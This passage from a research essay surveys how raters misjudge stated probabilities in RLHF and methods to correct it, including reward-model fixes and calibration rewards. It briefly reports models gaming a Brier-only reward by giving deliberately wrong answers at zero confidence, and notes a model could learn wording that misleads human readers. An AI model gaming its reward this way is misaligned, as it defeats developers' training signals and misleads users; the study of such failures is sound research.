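Yeung then had 85 people choose the more accurate of two analysts. Two thirds picked the one whose prediction mentioned the actual outcome, although the other had the better Brier score. Which analyst they considered more confident made no detectable difference, which is evidence against the idea that people inferred accuracy from confidence in this setting. People who were less comfortable with numbers made the mistake more often. In a further experiment, 74% of participants agreed that the two wordings were logically the same, but the wording still affected their ratings, so understanding the probabilities isn't enough to use them properly.

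Raters can also distinguish degrees of confidence in verbal hedges. The annotators in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* rated "I cannot confirm" between 25 and 45 out of 100, "If I recall correctly, it might have been" between 45 and 65, and "I'm positive" between 85 and 95. These few examples count against the strongest form of the coarse explanation, that people have only levels such as true, false and unsure. They are consistent with the weaker form that the digitization experiments support, that people have finer degrees of belief but ignore them when they judge an answer.

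### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving every rater the same evidence and varying only the reply. Raters would read that of 100 past patients with certain symptoms, 70 had illness A and 30 had illness B. They would also learn that every reply comes from the same system, which has seen only these records, so a more confident reply can't come from a better-informed source. The experimenters would then randomly assign replies that give A a probability of 50%, 60% and so on up to 100%, or that say only "A" or "I think it's A".

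Only half of the raters would learn the patient's diagnosis before rating. Each would rate single replies from 0 to 100 and choose between pairs of them. Some replies would appear twice, and different groups would get different instructions. A separate group, like most raters in practice, would get neither the records nor any information about the source.

The benchmark is a rater who judges by expected Brier loss without knowing the diagnosis. For replies from 50% to 100%, the losses are 0.25, 0.22, 0.21, 0.22, 0.25 and 0.30, so the ratings should peak at 70%. The explanations predict different departures from that curve:

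| Explanation | Predicted ratings | What should change them |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse representation | Flat across most numbers, with a jump at some threshold | Little, even if B is dangerous |
| Inference about the source | Higher for more confident replies | Learning that every reply has the same source and evidence |
| Taste for useful answers | Low for "I think it's A", but not for "70% A, 30% B" when B matters | The cost of missing B |
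| Instructions | Higher or lower for all uncertain replies | Different instructions |
| Unstable preferences | Different when the same reply comes up again | Order, wording or time on the task |
| Comparison format | Peak at 70% on the scale, while the highest number wins most choices | Hiding the diagnosis |

Varying the loss from missing B should show whether raters prefer useful answers or ignore the less likely possibility. Suppose a patient loses 1 unit by taking a test for B and 10 units if B is missed. With a 30% chance of B, a patient who skips the test loses 3 units on average, so a reply that prompts the test saves 2. If missing B means losing only 2 units, the average loss from skipping the test is 0.6, so the patient is right to skip it and mentioning B has no practical value. Raters who care about usefulness should therefore favor "70% A, 30% B" over "A" more strongly when the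 loss is 10. For raters who treat A as certain, the size of the loss should make no difference. Both versions of the case would have to describe B at equal length, because drawing attention to a possibility can itself make people consider it.

The comparison between ratings and choices is harder to interpret. Once raters know the diagnosis, their average ratings will peak at 70% only if they penalize large misses more than proportionally, as the Brier score does. If their ratings fall linearly with the distance between the stated number and the outcome, 100% gets the highest average rating even on a fine scale. Before attributing the result to the choice format, researchers should therefore check how ratings change with the stated number when A is right and when B is right.

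The experiment would also need about 2,200 independent choices for each comparison to have 80% power to distinguish a 47% preference from an even split. It would need more in practice, because choices by the same person aren't fully independent.

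## Can a reward learner include a model of the rater's mind?

In the Bradley–Terry model, raters compare the true rewards of two answers and make random mistakes. If raters misperceive answers in a predictable way, a developer can build the misperception into the formula. Let m(x) stand for the rater's mental version of answer x. The choice then depends on the rewards of the two mental versions:

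P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(m(x₁)) − r(m(x₂)))))

The developer takes m from psychology and searches for the reward function r that makes the recorded choices most probable. The developer then trains the language model on r(x), the reward of the answer as written.

Suppose m turns every probability above 50% into certainty. "70% A, 30% B" and a plain "A" then have the same mental version, so the formula predicts an even split between them whatever their rewards. If raters pick the plain reply slightly more often, the reward learner has to attribute this to something else, such as brevity, so it no longer learns that honest probabilities are bad. The ratings still provide no evidence that they are good, because the raters discarded the probabilities before choosing.

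### Raters who round at different points

Some of the information survives if raters round at different points. Suppose raters see one answer at a time and approve it if the stated probability reaches their personal threshold. If everyone's threshold is 50%, they all approve both "55% A" and "95% A". Any two rewards high enough for approval fit these labels equally well, so the developer can't recover the difference between the answers, however many such raters take part.

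Now suppose the thresholds spread evenly from 50% to 100%. A rater approves an answer with a stated probability of q if their threshold is no higher than q, so the share who approve is

(q − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2q − 1

The share of raters who approve is 10% for "55% A" and 90% for "95% A". Each rater gives only a yes or a no, but the developer can infer the probability from the share. Small differences take many ratings to detect. "70% A" gets 40% approval and "75% A" gets 50%, and a developer would need almost 400 ratings of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

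The developer also has to know how the thresholds vary. If they range from 70% to 100%, half of the raters approve "85% A". A developer who assumes a range of 50% to 100% will infer 75% from that approval rate, and more ratings won't correct the mistake. The developer can measure thresholds by showing raters the same answer with different numbers. Dewitt and colleagues' study of cancer tests suggests that thresholds vary, but little can be learned about the spread from the averages they reported.

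The developer needs to learn from raters whether the stated probability was right. Recovering the probability itself isn't enough, because the developer can read it in the answer. Raters who approve any stated probability above their threshold will approve "95% A" whether the evidence supports 95% or 60%. To judge whether 95% was right, they would have to compare it with their own belief about A.

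Suppose raters compare the probability in a reply with their own belief, but round both. A rater who is p sure of A approves a reply that gives A probability q if p and q fall on the same side of the rater's threshold. If thresholds are spread evenly from 50% to 100%, the share of raters who approve is 1 − 2|q − p|. When the raters are 70% sure of A, all of them approve "70% A", 60% approve "50% A", and 40% approve a plain "A", which they read as certainty. As a group, they reward the honest number most, even though each rater rounds. If they all had a threshold of 60%, "70% A" and the plain "A" would tie.

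This result depends on the raters having the same evidence as the model. Raters with an answer key are certain of A on 70% of questions and certain of B on the other 30%. Their average approval is 0.8q − 0.1, which is highest when q is 100%, so they reward false certainty, as they did when they compared pairs of replies.

### Bias or preference?

Without further assumptions, a developer who doesn't know how raters distort answers can't learn both the distortion and the reward from the ratings alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, the process that turns the reward into behavior. For any reward function, some planner makes it fit everything the person does, because a planner can produce the observed behavior no matter what the reward is.

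Raters who choose "A" over "70% A, 30% B" may want plain answers and be choosing correctly, may want accurate probabilities but misread them, or may not care and pick the shorter reply out of habit. More ratings of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations, because all three fit them equally well.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do to break such ties, doesn't help here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Some absurd descriptions are about as short as any, such as one of a person who wants nothing and acts by rote, or one of a person who wants the exact opposite of what we think and always picks the worst option. A description that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. They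 argue for this last claim but don't prove it, and the whole result assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a developer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which no amount of observation can provide. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, but they don't always agree. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which answer to the Allais paradox was rational. People disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The paradox concerns how much extra value certainty deserves, so people could also disagree about whether preferring a plain "A" is an error. For factual questions, though, it seems safe to assume that readers want accurate beliefs.

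Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how far two modest assumptions can go. They simulated people who move around a grid to reach valuable squares, some of them shortsighted or overconfident, and had a neural network infer the value of the squares from their routes. In one version, the network first studied 7,000 tasks with known rewards to learn how the person plans. In another, it began by assuming that the person was close to optimal and adjusted from there. Shah and colleagues then measured how much reward a perfect planner would earn by relying on the inferred values, averaged over 12 kinds of simulated people:

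| Approach | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the person makes random errors | 79.7% |
| Learn the bias from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the bias, starting from near-optimal behavior | 86.4% |
| Learn the bias with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Shah and colleagues are cautious about the other rows because a neural network plans imprecisely. When the person was optimal, an exact planner earned 98.1%, against about 87% for the network that learned from known rewards. They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. But an exact planner is better only if its model of the person is correct. Over all 12 kinds of people it averaged only 71.9%, because it failed badly with most of those who made random errors.

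For ratings, the tasks with known rewards could be questions where the developer has chosen the evidence, as in the proposed experiment with 100 patient records. The developer would learn from these how raters depart from the most accurate reply, then correct for it on other questions. This assumes that people have the same bias on every subject, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. People expect different levels of precision in different subjects, so a correction learned from medical questions may not suit questions about elections.

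### The value of a good model and the cost of a bad one

A person with a known bias can reveal more about what they want than a rational person would, as Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021). In one of their simulations, a driver has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges much the same way whether or not they like speed. A shortsighted driver who likes speed tries to overtake and goes off the road, while one who cares less about speed merges normally. A program that is told the driver is shortsighted can therefore infer how much the driver cares about speed.

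Chan and colleagues scored the program by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the driver's true reward, so lower scores are better. With four possible rewards, a blind guess scores ln 4, or 1.39. The program scored 1.38 after watching the farsighted driver and 0.69 after watching the most shortsighted one. In a set of small random decision problems, every bias they tested improved inference at some strength, except a version of prospect theory that changes how people value gains and losses.

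Mistakes in ratings can also be informative. A rater who always picks the better of two answers reveals only which is better, while one who makes more mistakes when the answers are close also reveals, over many repetitions, how close they are. A known bias helps if it makes people's behavior depend more on what the reward learner is trying to infer. Rounding at a shared threshold makes behavior depend less on it, because people then respond to different probabilities in the same way.

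Chan and colleagues found that treating systematically biased people as merely noisy, as the Bradley–Terry model does with raters, could leave a program with worse estimates of their rewards than it had before seeing any data. The estimates were often much better when the program assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. This is encouraging for a developer who knows that raters use thresholds but not exactly where they lie, although Chan and colleagues didn't simulate thresholds.

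Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate a model of a person needs to be. In the worst case, even a tiny inaccuracy is too much. For any set of recorded actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. This person is contrived, because they differ from the model at precisely the recorded actions. Under an additional condition, Hong and colleagues prove a reassuring limit:

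average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between real and assumed behavior

The condition is that the logarithm of each choice's probability curves downward at a rate of at least c as the reward parameters change. It fails if an option can become less popular as a reward rises, then become popular again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues give the example that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better.

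To apply the condition to the threshold example, suppose the developer has to infer q from approvals. If all raters share one threshold, the chance of approval is the same everywhere on a given side of it, so c is 0 and the formula sets no limit on the error. If thresholds are spread evenly from 50% to 100%, c is 4. When the developer assumed that range but the thresholds started at 70%, the KL divergence for "85% A" was about 0.087. The formula's limit on the error is then 21 percentage points, and the actual error was 10.

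Hong and colleagues also tested their result on 10 people who played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed. As the researchers changed their model of the player from near-optimal to more like the real players, its estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved. No one has a comparably accurate model of how raters read probabilities, so a developer would have to use a rougher one.

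### Adjusting the rationality parameter

The simplest change is to keep the Bradley–Terry model but estimate β instead of fixing it at 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues ask a person to pursue a known goal, find the β that makes the person's choices most probable, and then use that β to infer other goals.

In simulations, estimating β helped with people who made random errors, were shortsighted, or cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience. It did not help with people who were too optimistic about uncertain events. Ghosal and colleagues measured regret, which is the share of the possible improvement over random behavior that a program loses by relying on the inferred reward. For a simulated person who was both shortsighted and focused on intense moments, estimating β reduced regret from 0.37 to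 0.11. A perfect model of both biases reduced it to 0.05.

A developer who is unsure of β should guess low. If people choose perfectly, the true reward remains among the best explanations of their choices at any β. But the probability of a mistake under the true reward shrinks exponentially as β rises, so a high β leads the program to draw confident conclusions from errors.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people. Estimating β helped when participants demonstrated a route with deliberately awkward controls. It made little difference when they compared two routes, because they did this almost perfectly. RLHF mainly uses comparisons, but two answers to an uncertain question are harder to compare than two routes across a colored grid.

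As with the Linda problem, no single β can reverse a tendency to prefer the worse answer. A developer who doesn't know what kind of bias to expect can also look for signs that the model is missing something. In *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, a workshop paper, Siththaranjan and colleagues count the mental processes behind seemingly irrational choices as hidden context. Their method, distributional preference learning, estimates a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of just one. When they used it to train chatbots, it detected hidden context in the ratings and made the chatbots more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. A wide distribution can be a sign that something unrecorded affects the ratings, but it doesn't show whether raters are misreading an answer or want different things.

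Leon Lang and Patrick Forré proposed a more explicit approach in 2025. They model what evaluators believe an AI system has done and interpret the feedback accordingly. They analyze how much ambiguity about the reward remains, and when none does. The developer doesn't need an exact model of the beliefs, as long as the model is flexible enough to include the true ones. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from large pretrained AI systems, but their proposal is mostly theoretical. For ratings of "70% A", the relevant belief would be what the rater takes the answer to mean. If raters all applied the same threshold, their ratings would still not distinguish 55% from 95%.

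### What training methods borrow from prospect theory

Some training methods already use ideas from prospect theory, but not to model how raters read a stated probability. The best known is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, from *KTO* (2024). It learns from single answers that people have labeled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs of answers. In the paper's experiments, it matched or outperformed methods that learn from pairs.

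KTO uses prospect theory's idea that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. In the theory's usual form, an outcome z above the reference point z₀ has a value of (z − z₀)^α, and an outcome below it has a value of −λ(z₀ − z)^α. An α below 1 means that each further gain matters less, and a λ above 1 means that losses matter more than equal gains.

In KTO, z is the natural logarithm of an answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the original model. If training makes an answer twice as likely, z is ln 2, or 0.69. *MR-Align* (2025), a paper on factual accuracy, explains that the loss for each answer is a constant minus its value. Training therefore moves desirable answers above the reference point and undesirable ones below it. If every rater approves both "55% A" and "95% A", KTO gets the same label for both.

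KTO leaves out the other half of prospect theory, the weighting function that describes how people distort probabilities. Liu and colleagues add it in Humanline, but they apply it to the probability that the model will produce a particular answer. If a model writes "70% A" once in 50 attempts, Humanline applies the function to the 2% chance of getting that answer, not to the 70% stated in it.

Humanline makes two changes to training. It frequently updates the reference model, and it limits how much a change in any one token's probability can count, to a factor of about 4.5 in either direction. With these changes, models trained on existing answers matched models trained on newly generated ones, provided the existing answers were good enough. This makes training cheaper but doesn't correct for raters who misread probabilities.

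A developer could instead include the weighting function in m and apply it to the number in the answer. Under this model, raters treat "70% A" as if it were worth 0.53. The developer could reverse this curve, unlike a shared threshold, because it gives each probability a different weight. This assumes that raters follow the same curve for answers as for money.

### A language model as bias detector

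Horter and colleagues tested a method that doesn't need a mathematical model of each bias. They give every comparison its own β, based on a language model's estimate of how likely it is that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. If that probability is D, then

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. A choice with a D of 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 gets 0.05, so the formula works almost like a switch that keeps or discards each choice.

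Using separate β values instead of a single one can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the unbiased alternative. With equal β values, the biased answer gets the higher reward. If the β for the one unbiased choice is more than three times the β for each of the other choices, the unbiased answer gets the higher reward.

The main experiment used a dataset of about 29,000 multiple-choice questions covering 29 cognitive biases. Horter and colleagues reduced each question to two options, one unbiased and one typical of the bias. They then created training data in which the biased option won three comparisons out of four. A small language model, Mistral 7B, served as the detector. They trained a reward model on these data, used it to train another version of Mistral 7B, and tested the result on 2,900 new questions:

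| Model | Chose the unbiased option |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% |
| Trained with a fixed or random β | About 2% |
| Trained with β from the detector | 67.6% |

The middle row is another example of training amplifying a bias, since labels that favored the biased option 75% of the time produced a model that almost always chose it. The detector prevented this, but 67.6% is a moderate score because random guessing between two options would be right 50% of the time.

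The result depended on the proportion of biased labels. When biased and unbiased labels were equally common, the method raised the share of unbiased choices from 47.9% to 82.7%. With five biased labels for every unbiased one, the share was 53.5%, compared with 1.8% for a fixed β. The method also raised the share for a different language model, Qwen3 8B, from 45.8% before training to 60.0%.

The detector has to judge the specific choice, not just the question. In a test by Horter and colleagues on a smaller dataset of 205 questions, the trained model was right 54.6% of the time when β depended on how biased the chosen answer seemed. This fell to 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β, when β depended only on whether the question seemed likely to cause bias. A developer therefore couldn't correct for coarse representation simply by giving less weight to all ratings of uncertain questions, because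 that would also discount the choices of raters who read the probabilities correctly.

Horter and colleagues simulated the biased choices in these experiments by labeling the biased option as the winner in a set proportion of comparisons. Real raters may have good reasons for choosing an answer that looks biased, and the developer has no list of which choices were mistakes.

For certain biases, the detector consistently identified the wrong option as the biased one. Horter and colleagues used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find these biases and reversed the detector's scores for them. They also chose k and θ using questions with known answers. A developer would need similar examples for each bias and would have to know which bias each question might involve.

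The method failed when the detector failed. Compared with a fixed β, it raised the share of unbiased choices by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the detector identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four that it identified with less than 55% accuracy.

A rough calculation shows why the results are close to all or nothing. Suppose the detector keeps or discards each choice outright and is right with probability a. It then keeps a share a of the unbiased choices and 1 − a of the biased ones. If there are three biased choices for every unbiased one, the unbiased choices are a majority of those kept only if a > 3(1 − a), so the detector must be right more than 75% of the time. If there are five, the threshold rises to about 83%.

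Horter and colleagues are more optimistic about a weak detector. They added noise to its scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, and found that, on average, its correct verdicts still helped more than its wrong ones harmed. But they only recalculated the β values, without retraining the models. By the rough calculation, a detector with 57% accuracy couldn't overcome a majority of three to one.

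The comparison with a fixed β also does not show how much the human choices contribute. If the formula discards most choices that the detector flags as biased, the reward model mainly learns from the detector. Training on the detector's verdicts alone would test this, but Horter and colleagues compare their method only with fixed and random values of β and with the untrained model.

To use this method for probabilistic answers, a developer would need a detector for cases where a rater chose "A" over "70% A, 30% B" because of a misreading. Language models may be poor at this because some AI judges are biased against hedges. They might treat the rater's mistake as a sound choice and give it a high β. The records of 100 patients would be a good first test because the developer could check whether the detector flags choices that conflict with the evidence.

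Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding what people say they prefer risks paternalism, but they justify it for biases that decades of experiments have established as errors. That justification is weaker for overriding a preference for a plain "A". Someone who needs a quick answer and would do the same thing at 70% as at 100% has a good reason to choose it, but a detector given only the two replies could misclassify that choice as a bias.

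## Can the rating task or the training target be changed instead?

A developer can try to avoid the raters' distortion instead of modeling it. One way is to give raters a task that doesn't require them to weigh a probability within a single choice. Another is to correct the reward model after it has been trained on the ratings. Where the right answer is known, the developer can leave raters out and score the model's stated confidence against that answer.

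### Teaching people to follow the formula

Reward learning usually starts with a formula for how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to choose the way the formula assumes. Their participants compared short paths that a delivery vehicle takes across a grid. Each move subtracts a point, a coin adds one and the destination adds 50. People can judge a path by its outcome (the points collected along it) or by its decision quality (how close each move comes to the best available one). A path that picks up coins while heading away from the destination can have the better outcome despite worse decisions.

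In the first study, the screen showed each path's score for either outcome or decision quality, but nobody told participants to use it. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of the scores and practiced with feedback. The third changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", people read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows whether choices moved detectably toward the intended standard, compared with a control group:

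| Change | People per group | Toward outcome | Toward decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the score | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes | No |

Showing or teaching the scores brought choices close to the intended standard, while rewording the question had a small effect. Participants who learned to calculate decision quality and then had to learn a second game reported more trouble concentrating, which may be why the training didn't carry over.

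A better fit to the formula didn't always produce a better reward. When people had learned to judge by outcome, their choices matched the formula more closely than the control group's, but the reward the program inferred from those choices led to worse behavior. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the outcome formula, which can leave the reward ambiguous.

The difference between outcomes and decisions also matters for probabilistic answers, although the studies didn't involve them. In the 70/30 case, a plain "A" that turns out to be right is like a reckless bet that paid off. Raters with an answer key reward the outcome, but the developer wants them to reward the reply that best fitted the evidence. A follow-up study came closer to this situation by adding tunnels that send the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision can end badly. Asking about "better decision-making" didn't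 detectably change the choices of the 10 people in that group. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" did shift choices toward decision quality, although the researchers had designed that question for another purpose. Wording can therefore matter, but a developer would have to test each version.

Training raters in probability could backfire, because raters who apply the Brier score with an answer key reward false certainty. They would have to learn to judge a reply by its expected score given the evidence, and ignore the actual outcome. Understanding probability may still not be enough, since most of Yeung's participants agreed that two forecasts were logically the same but rated them differently.

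### Asking for separate scores

Another option is to ask the rater how likely A is to be right, instead of which reply is better. A program then uses the Brier score to compare the rater's probability with the one in each reply. If the rater is 70% sure of A, the honest reply, which also gives 70%, scores 0.09 better than a plain "A" that claims certainty. A choice between replies would not record the size of that difference.

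The experiments on belief digitization suggest that this could help, because people had graded beliefs and ignored them only at the next step, and a program can do that step for them. But the result depends on how accurate the rater's estimate is. Steyvers and colleagues collected such estimates for uncertain answers, and the estimates were higher for right answers than for wrong ones only about 60% of the time. The study didn't use the estimates for training.

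Raters could instead look up the facts and mark each answer right or wrong, and the program could then score the stated confidence against that mark. Raters wouldn't have to handle probabilities, but they would still have to find the errors. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers caught about one in eleven errors in assertive answers. If a model is right 70% of the time and raters catch errors at that rate, they mark 0.7 + 0.3 × 10/11, or 97%, of its answers as right. The model then scores highest by stating 97% confidence.

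Developers could also give more weight to ratings that raters feel sure about, which the UK AI Security Institute lists as a possible remedy. This resembles giving each choice its own β, except that the weight comes from the rater instead of a bias detector. Suppose 54% of raters choose the plain version of an answer and 46% choose the hedged one. Weighting cancels the bias toward the plain version if raters who chose the hedged one are on average 1.17 times (54/46) as confident as the others. If raters who chose the plain version are more confident by that factor, weighting doubles the reward gap from 0.16 to 0.32.

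People who round a probability may not feel less sure of their judgment. In Dewitt and colleagues' study of cancer tests, the people who acted as if they knew which test was right were about as confident in their judgment as those who changed nothing. Weighting ratings by confidence also can't help with raters who have an answer key, because they are always sure.

### Correcting the reward model

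Leng and colleagues propose two ways to correct reward models' bias toward high stated confidence. Both are named after PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common training algorithm for RLHF.

PPO-M retrains the reward model. It starts from ordinary pairs of chosen and rejected answers and makes two copies of each answer, one with a random high confidence score and one with a random low score. The loss for each pair is

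−ln σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − ln σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

where R is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. The first term is small when the chosen answer scores higher with high confidence, and the second is small when the rejected answer scores higher with low confidence. The developer needs no new ratings and no answer key.

PPO-M's main weakness is that it treats the rater's chosen answer as correct. If raters chose a wrong answer for its assertive tone, PPO-M teaches the reward model that this answer deserves high confidence. If both answers are right, the reward model still learns that the rejected one deserves low confidence. Leng and colleagues reduce the problem by using only pairs with a large gap in quality scores, but those scores can contain the same mistakes as the raters' choices.

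PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. The program removes the stated confidence from an answer, gets the reward r for what remains, and compares it with a running average of recent rewards, a. With the stated confidence s rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the adjusted reward is

r + 2(r − a)(s − 0.5)

Confidence therefore raises the reward of an above-average answer and lowers the reward of a below-average one. Suppose the running average is 1, a right answer scores 3, and a wrong answer scores −1. Stating full confidence changes these rewards to 5 and −3, while zero confidence changes both to 1.

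But under PPO-C, a model that is 70% sure gets a higher expected reward for stating 100% than for stating 70%. Its expected reward is 1.8 before the adjustment, 2.12 if it states 70%, and 2.6 if it states 100%. Because the adjustment is linear in s, either the lowest or the highest value of s always gives at least as much expected reward as any value in between. PPO-M compares only high scores with low ones, so neither method gives the model a reason to distinguish 70% from 80%. In theory, both encourage the coarse confidence that a developer would want to correct.

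Both methods improved calibration. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, PPO-M lowered Llama 3 8B's calibration error by 6.44 percentage points. Its accuracy was 77.0%, compared with 74.3% for a model trained on the same prompts with an uncorrected reward model. On common-sense questions, the calibration error was 0.05 after PPO-C, compared with 0.17 after ordinary PPO.

A model's calibration error can fall without its stated confidence getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On those common-sense questions, a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 58% of the time after PPO-C, the same as after ordinary PPO (guessing would give 50%). The model had mostly become less confident overall. After PPO-M, Llama 3 was right only about 12% of the time when it answered the math problems without reasoning first, yet its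 calibration error was still 0.84, so it must have stated near-certainty in almost every answer.

Other researchers got less favorable results on trivia questions. In *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), the calibration error was 0.33 with PPO-M and 0.36 with PPO-C, against 0.35 for an untrained model that stated its confidence. The researchers were testing a competing method of their own, but the results suggest that the two corrections don't work everywhere.

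Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, its activations. Fein and colleagues collect activations for the same answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to hedging, called a linear probe. If h is the activation for a new answer and p is the probe, scaled to length 1, the correction replaces h with

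h − α(p · h)p

Here p · h measures how far the activation extends in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. Setting α = 1 removes all of it, and the model calculates the reward from what is left.

The correction reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models tested. The models still preferred direct answers on questions they could answer correctly, but began to prefer hedged answers on questions they got wrong. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

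Stated confidence was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the right answer to each question and checked which label each reward model scored highest. They then calculated the correlation between the preferred label and whether the reward model could identify the right answer:

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
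| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Full correction more than doubled the correlation for the two Qwen models but more than halved it for the two Llama models, probably because the Llama models' response to confidence contained useful information as well as bias. A developer therefore needs questions with known answers to choose α. The probe can remove a penalty for sounding unsure, but it doesn't reward the right degree of doubt. Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model with the corrected hedging scores, so they don't show whether the model would hedge more, or at the right times.

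### Rewarding an honest number

A proper scoring rule does reward the right degree of doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to reason about a question, give an answer and state its confidence q. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier loss. The reward is

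- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right,
- −q² if it is wrong.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q = p, where it equals p², so the model also does best by choosing the most likely answer. In the 70/30 case, the average reward is 0.49 for answering "A" with 70% confidence, 0.40 for "A" with 100%, and 0.09 for "B" with 30%.

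The reward for right answers is essential. With the Brier loss alone, an honest answer with 70% confidence has an expected loss of 0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence has no loss. Models learn to exploit this. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* reports that training a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on the Brier loss alone reduced accuracy to almost zero on all four datasets. Restoring the reward for right answers but doubling the Brier loss only partly fixed the problem. The expected reward for an honest answer is then 2p² − p, where p is the probability that the answer is right. This is negative when p is below 50%, so on hard questions the model still gets more reward for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. On a reading task, accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on the hardest questions and from 63% to 53%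 on the easiest. When the reward for right answers was combined with the ordinary Brier loss, accuracy hardly changed.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets:

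| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on the task it was trained for, with little loss of accuracy. On other tasks the error was 0.21, which is less than half of what ordinary training produced but still large. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence in several incompatible answers could also add up to more than 100%, which is a problem for replies like "70% A, 30% B". *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the Brier score to train reasoning models.

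Bani-Harouni and colleagues use a different proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome. They close the loophole by having the model generate its answer first and training only the confidence that follows, on a scale from 0 to 10. For Llama 3 8B, this reduced the calibration error on trivia questions from 0.35 to 0.02 and left accuracy at 63%. Right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones 86% of the time, up from 59%, so the model had learned more than general caution. The calibration error also fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions, which the model wasn't trained on, but it didn't improve on common-sense questions.

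They also trained the model on questions with several right answers and had it give a separate confidence score for each answer it listed. The calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.08. Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to asking for a list of possibilities, though the answers didn't compete with each other as A and B do.

These methods teach models to state numbers, but people often express doubt in words. LACIE, a 2024 method by Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, trains a model's wording instead. As Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe it, one model answers questions and a second, acting as the listener, infers from the wording how confident the answer is. Training favors wording that leads the listener to trust right answers and doubt wrong ones. This requires questions with known answers and a listener that interprets hedges as people do. Some AI judges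 react to hedges much more strongly than people do, so a model could learn wording that suits the simulated listener but misleads human readers. LACIE's reported calibration error on trivia questions was 0.12, higher than the 0.02 for Rewarding Doubt, but LACIE's figure is based on the listener's trust rather than a stated number.

### Tests that reward guessing

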